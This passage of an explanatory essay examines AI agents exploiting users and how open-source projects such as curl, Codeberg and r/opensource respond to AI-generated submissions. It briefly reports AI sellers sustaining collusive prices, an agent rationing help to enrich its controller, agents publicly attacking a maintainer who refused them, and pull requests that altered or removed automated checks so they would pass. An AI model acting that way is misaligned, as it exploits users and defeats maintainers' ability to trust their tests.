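A few independent partners can make a large difference. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) shows that in markets where AI sellers keep prices high, prices can fall even if very few human sellers break away and use simple strategies. But if the AI sellers notice who has broken away and adapt, prices can stay high however many sellers there are.

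### A supplier without rivals

A person who depends on one agent may put up with a lot before leaving. With b at 3 and c at 1, an agent that always helps is worth 2 a round to its user. If the user has no other supplier and could earn only 0.5 without the agent, the agent can help in only half of the rounds and the user would be no better off leaving. Its controller keeps the other 1.5. Better recognition and honest gossip would not help, because the user may already know exactly what is happening.

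An honest rival limits this loss only to the extent that users can switch easily. If a user would lose 5 units by switching, through lost records and the need to form new habits, and the arrangement would last another ten rounds, the old agent can take up to 0.5 units a round before the user gains by leaving. Having several agents from the same controller doesn't limit the loss, because the controller can worsen all their terms at once.

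Users can protect themselves by keeping a second supplier, but like checking partners, this seems wasteful when nobody has been exploiting them. If a backup costs 0.1 a round and would prevent a loss of 1.5, it is worth having only if the user thinks there is at least a 7% chance that the main supplier will exploit its position. Each user can also rely on others to keep the rival in business, but if they all do so, nobody has an alternative when the main supplier's terms get worse.

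## What does it cost communities to keep AI agents out?

Open-source software projects show what people must do and give up to keep AI agents out. Anyone can read and reuse an open-source project's code, and by custom anyone can propose a change, which developers call a pull request. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, review these proposals and decide which to accept. Since 2025 they have received large numbers of careless submissions, known as "AI slop". Some come from people using AI tools and others from agents acting on their own, and maintainers often can't tell which. In 2026 many projects made it harder for outsiders to take part. Their experience tests the last of the five conditions, that those who exclude a cheat can bear the resulting losses.

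### Cheap to write, slow to review

Developers on GitHub, the largest platform for such projects, now merge more than 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, reviewing one still takes a person about as long as it used to.

Suppose a review takes an hour and a useful change saves the maintainers four hours of work. Reviewing a random submission is then worthwhile only if more than one in four is useful. But a sender who takes five minutes to produce a submission, and values an accepted one at ten hours of work, gains by sending more as long as more than one in 120 is accepted. When the share of useful submissions is between those two rates, submissions keep arriving even though maintainers lose time on the average one. A few senders can use up the shared review time, and honest newcomers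 wait in the same queue.

An accepted change can be very valuable to the sender because recruiters look at candidates' GitHub profiles, as the maintainer Neil (2026) points out in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*. A job-seeker can now ask an AI model to list interesting projects, find problems in them and submit fixes, without ever using the software. A bad submission wastes the maintainers' time but takes little of the sender's, so it is exploitative by the test of whom the mistakes harm, whether or not the sender means any harm.

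Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, studied how the spread of AI tools affected 294 widely used projects, with more than two million pull requests and issues (threads for reporting problems). They used earlier trends to estimate what would have happened from 2025 on without that spread. Pull requests increased, and projects accepted those from one-time contributors about 18% less often than the trend predicted. The method can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in 2025, and the drop could reflect worse submissions, stricter reviewers or both.

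### curl stops paying for bug reports

curl, a program for transferring data, runs on perhaps 30 billion devices and other installations. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws, with rewards from $500 to $10,000. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, credits the scheme with 87 confirmed flaws, for which researchers received more than $100,000. More than 15% of reports used to be correct, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were. If checking a report takes two hours, finding one real flaw took about 13 hours at the old rate and at least 40 at the new one.

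Stenberg first tried to identify the worst senders. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), he added a form requiring people to declare whether they had used AI. That worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used it. Banned users could return with a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. This removed the financial reason to invent flaws, without anyone having to judge who was honest or set a test that could be evaded. But honest researchers lost their pay too. Stenberg rejected the alternative of charging a small fee per report, partly because it would deter some people who had found real flaws.

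It is hard to say how well this worked. Reports declined in February, but curl had also moved to a different reporting platform. In March it returned to the old platform, still without rewards, and the slop did not come back. "The slop situation is not a problem anymore," Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement, because nearly every report now involved AI. The confirmed share had returned to about 15%, according to daily.dev's summary of the post, but the number of reports had doubled again. If we set the total for 2024 at 100, Stenberg's figures imply roughly the following:

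| | Reports per year | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 2025 | 225 | 11 | 214 |
| Pace from March 2026 | 450 | 68 | 382 |

The team was therefore rejecting more reports than in the worst year of slop, although the share that described real flaws had tripled. In a weekly email in April, Stenberg described many of the rejected reports as ordinary bugs or cases of unclear documentation. Keeping cheats out could no longer solve the problem, because most of the work now came from people who had found a real issue.

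In July, curl's maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that they felt relief within days and had time for neglected features. One report reached his private email address, and he ignored it. He doubted that attackers had gained an advantage, but admitted that nobody knew yet. In October, the maintainers prepared to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including curl's first of high severity since 2023. Nothing shows that the July break delayed their discovery, but refusing all reports means refusing any serious ones that arrive during the break.

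Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no new company signed up. Businesses that use curl leave others to sort the reports, much like second-order free riders.

### Keeping strangers out

In February, GitHub (2026) began letting maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people the project has already given access. In June it offered the same restriction for issues. Some projects have their own rules restricting outsiders. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that the Ladybird web browser accepts no pull requests from non-maintainers, and that tldraw and Flue reportedly close outsiders' pull requests automatically and direct them to issues or discussions.

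A new account does not get around a collaborators-only rule, because it isn't a collaborator either. But the rule also keeps out every honest newcomer. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, is more worried about the restriction on issues, because issues are the main way people who don't write code report problems.

A milder option, also from June, caps how many pull requests each outsider can have open in a project at once. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and since October they can automatically exempt accounts that are old enough or have had enough changes accepted. An honest contributor with several good ideas may have to wait, but a newcomer can still take part.

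The cap works best against one person who sends many proposals to the same project, but AI slop often arrives in other ways. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects up to July 2026 and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. These came from 1,074 accounts, so even a cap of one per account could have stopped at most 712. It would have stopped fewer in practice, because maintainers closed half of the rejected ones within about six and a half hours, and closing one lets the sender open another. GitHub also acknowledges that the cap does nothing about someone who sends pull requests to hundreds of projects.

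Exempting old accounts is another weakness, because people can revive or buy them. Neil mentions a contributor who had been almost inactive on GitHub from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier. The evidence that the cap helps is mostly praise from maintainers whom GitHub quotes. One at AutoGPT says the cap has made the team want to review pull requests again.

### Refusing work because AI made it

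Outright bans on AI-generated contributions are still uncommon. Chiang reports that 24 of the 221 large projects tracked by the site Open Source Says No banned them in November 2026. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found rules on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects examined, and 78% of those rules allowed AI-assisted work. Some bans are stricter than others. In the rules quoted by Open Source Says No, the photo manager immich asks people not to send pull requests generated by a language model, while the code library stb refuses even bug reports that an AI has reviewed.

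Maintainers usually can't see how someone produced a piece of code. Only 13.9% of the senders in Raskin and colleagues' sample disclosed at the outset that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. A ban can therefore penalise people who admit using AI while those who conceal it still get a review.

Raskin and colleagues also recorded why maintainers closed or marked the pull requests. One pull request could have several reasons, and these were among the most frequent:

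| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's rules on AI | 141 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| The changes had no value | 92 |
| The sender's profile | 82 |

Two projects supplied over 40% of the sample and most of the cases without a reason, so the proportions may not be typical. The search also covered only the 76 of the 10,000 projects that used words such as "slop" in titles or labels, so it must have missed many cases.

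The silence is understandable, because explaining a refusal takes time and refusing an agent can provoke a public attack, as it did at matplotlib. But an honest beginner who gets no explanation can't learn what to do better. Only 4.1% of the senders protested, but this doesn't show how many of them the maintainers had misjudged, because a newcomer may leave without protesting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier survey in which about 30% of people whose contributions projects had not accepted said that the experience had discouraged them.

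Maintainers who look for signs of AI can also suspect the wrong people. Stenberg told an audience in February that he recognised AI reports by their politeness, perfect English and excessive length. Those signs also fit a careful person who uses AI to correct their writing in a second language. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal program, says in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that he is a Mexican who writes typo-ridden English and that he had an AI tool fix the post. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI, and says their fixes have gone from mostly wrong to roughly right in the past year.

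AI use is a poor guide to quality in other projects too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compares pull requests from people who owned none of a project's code. Projects accepted 84.8% of those made with AI help and 78.4% of those made without it. Relatively few were AI-assisted, and people who did own code had more success without AI. Still, if these projects had refused all AI-assisted work from outsiders, they would have lost many changes they found good enough to accept.

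### A ban on hosting

Codeberg, a non-profit association that hosts open-source projects, acted for a different reason. In July 2026 its members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to ban "vibe-coded" projects, whose owners leave most of the programming to a language model. About half of the active members took part. In *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026) explain that some projects with a single developer and almost no users were using at least as much storage and computing as the largest community projects. Meanwhile, the price of one type of drive that Codeberg uses had risen from €700 to €3,700. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues also argue that people who generate single-use software for themselves stop sharing and improving common tools.

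Because of the vote, no volunteer had to decide alone which projects were unwelcome and take all the blame. But the rule still depends on how someone wrote the code, which the owner can conceal. A developer who uses AI sparingly and takes up little space may also worry about breaking it. Limits on storage and computing would address the expense more directly, but not the concern about collaboration.

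Excluding a project from Codeberg is unlikely to change how anyone programs, because the owner can move it to another host. It can still save Codeberg's association money, because the association no longer pays to host the project.

### Asking someone to vouch

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released a tool called Vouch in February 2026. A project that uses it accepts contributions only from people a trusted member has vouched for, and members can also block someone by denouncing them. According to Vouch's own description, each project decides who qualifies and what follows from a denunciation. Projects can share their lists, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, so one project can recognise someone another trusts.

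Requiring somebody to vouch for each new account is a very explicit form of gossip and exclusion, and the account is useless until somebody does. This requirement is most likely to shut out people who know nobody in the project, including most beginners and many people outside the usual professional circles.

Shared lists let newcomers join many projects by convincing only one, but they help cheats in the same way. If 20 projects accept one another's lists, and each independently has a 2% chance of wrongly vouching for a certain cheat, the cheat has a 33% chance of getting into all of them. If the projects also share denunciations, a single false one could shut an honest person out everywhere. Nakamaru and Yokoyama's simulations suggest that requiring several members to vouch would be safer, but it would make joining harder for people without contacts.

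A vouched contributor can also be an attacker. Chiang notes that two serious attacks, the backdoor in the compression tool xz and the Shai-Hulud worm, spread through releases from already trusted developer accounts. Limits on strangers would not have stopped those releases. Afroz and colleagues studied discussions among practitioners, some of whom suspected that people were using AI to build realistic GitHub profiles for such attacks. This would be another case of building a reputation in order to exploit it. Chiang argues that the new restrictions reduce the volume of submissions but do not solve the problem of trust, and that projects need more reviewers and tighter control over what trusted accounts can do.

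### A year old and three contributors

The year's harshest rules came from r/opensource, Reddit's main forum for open-source software, where a moderator on 24 October banned projects that use AI, are made by AI or are intended for it. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reports that even projects without AI had to be at least a year old and actively maintained, with an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. The person posting also needed a Reddit account at least a year old with significant activity.

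These tests are easy to apply because nobody has to read any code, but they measure how established a project is rather than how good it is. One developer who had maintained a package alone for nine years, without AI, no longer qualified. According to Stenberg, the median open-source project has one maintainer, so the rule on contributors may have excluded a large share of the projects the forum exists to discuss. A young team needs users and collaborators to become established, but it had to be established before it could use the forum to find them (Popular AI, 2026, *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*).

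A controller could pass the tests by inventing two extra contributors and letting an account age for a year. An honest developer who works alone is less likely to do this, so the rule may be harder on them than on a determined cheat.

The moderator also told people who don't speak English to find another community, because moderators could not tell AI-written posts from AI-translated ones. Popular AI suggests asking for the original text as well, so that moderators can check a doubtful translation. Anyone who tried to post and then asked for an exception would be permanently banned. The moderator justified this by estimating that there would be 20 such messages a day. At five minutes each, answering them would take a volunteer an hour and 40 minutes a day.

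When asked how moderators would distinguish different uses of AI, the moderator replied that there was no "objective" way to implement the policy. Another moderator, Dan Brown, objected to the rules and left the team within days, before anyone could tell whether the ban improved the posts. Brown cited stress and the escalating dispute. The first moderator promised adjustments on 26 October, but critics had already begun to set up rival forums.

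### Judging the work instead

Many critics of such bans agree that maintainers need protection, but want them to judge contributions by quality and accountability rather than by whether AI was used. Smith (2026) makes this case in *Reddit's r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem*, and several organisations have similar rules. The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted changes if a person signs for them and a tag discloses the assistance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation requires contributors to understand the code they submit. Ghostty, a terminal program that Hashimoto also created, asks people to link each pull request to an issue the project has already accepted.

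Reviewers say they favour this approach. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, whose answers suggest that they don't see AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change. They wanted each change to have a limited scope, an explanation, evidence of testing and someone who would answer questions and take responsibility later. They judged newcomers more by their behaviour during the review than by their profile alone. Reviewers may act differently from their survey answers when they have many changes waiting, as the many unexplained closures in Raskin and colleagues' sample suggest.

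Automated tests can lower the burden. No one at curl has to look at a pull request until it has passed 200 automated jobs, and Stenberg said in January that slop had not been a problem in pull requests, as it had been in security reports. But agents can get around such tests. In two of Raskin and colleagues' cases, the pull request had altered or removed the automated checks so that it would pass. Some projects ask for a screenshot as proof of testing, but in the discussions that Afroz and colleagues collected, someone complained about AI-generated screenshots of an interface that did not exist.

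Conversation is not a reliable test either. De Icaza describes people who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it replies. A maintainer can spend an hour this way before realising that the contributor understands nothing. The fairest signals take the most time to check, and maintainers lack that time, so they fall back on account age, contributor counts and writing style, even though these shut out honest people.

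### Who replaces the maintainers

A project that turns away occasional contributors loses little at first. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which occasional contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular projects but made less than 2% of the changes to the code. But over the years, some newcomers become reviewers. If a project has ten maintainers and a fifth of those remaining leave each year, only about five are left after three years unless others join.

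The flood also makes it harder to recognise and teach these newcomers. One mentor in Afroz and colleagues' study used to be able to tell from a beginner's code what had confused them, but language models now hide that confusion. Other mentors reported that their projects had stopped assigning tasks to beginners, or had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. ESLint, a code-checking tool, ended its paid contributor programme in November (Gooding, 2026, *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*).

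*A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) finds that popular projects have been accepting a smaller share of newcomers' changes, and names AI submissions as a possible cause. It is too early to know how many future maintainers projects have lost, because becoming one can take years. Afroz and colleagues also asked 229 practitioners about 11 possible responses, and found that communities favour low-effort defences that protect reviewers now but can leave projects closed to outsiders in the long term. A project can manage for a while when it excludes outsiders, but it may be losing the people it would later need to enforce that exclusion.
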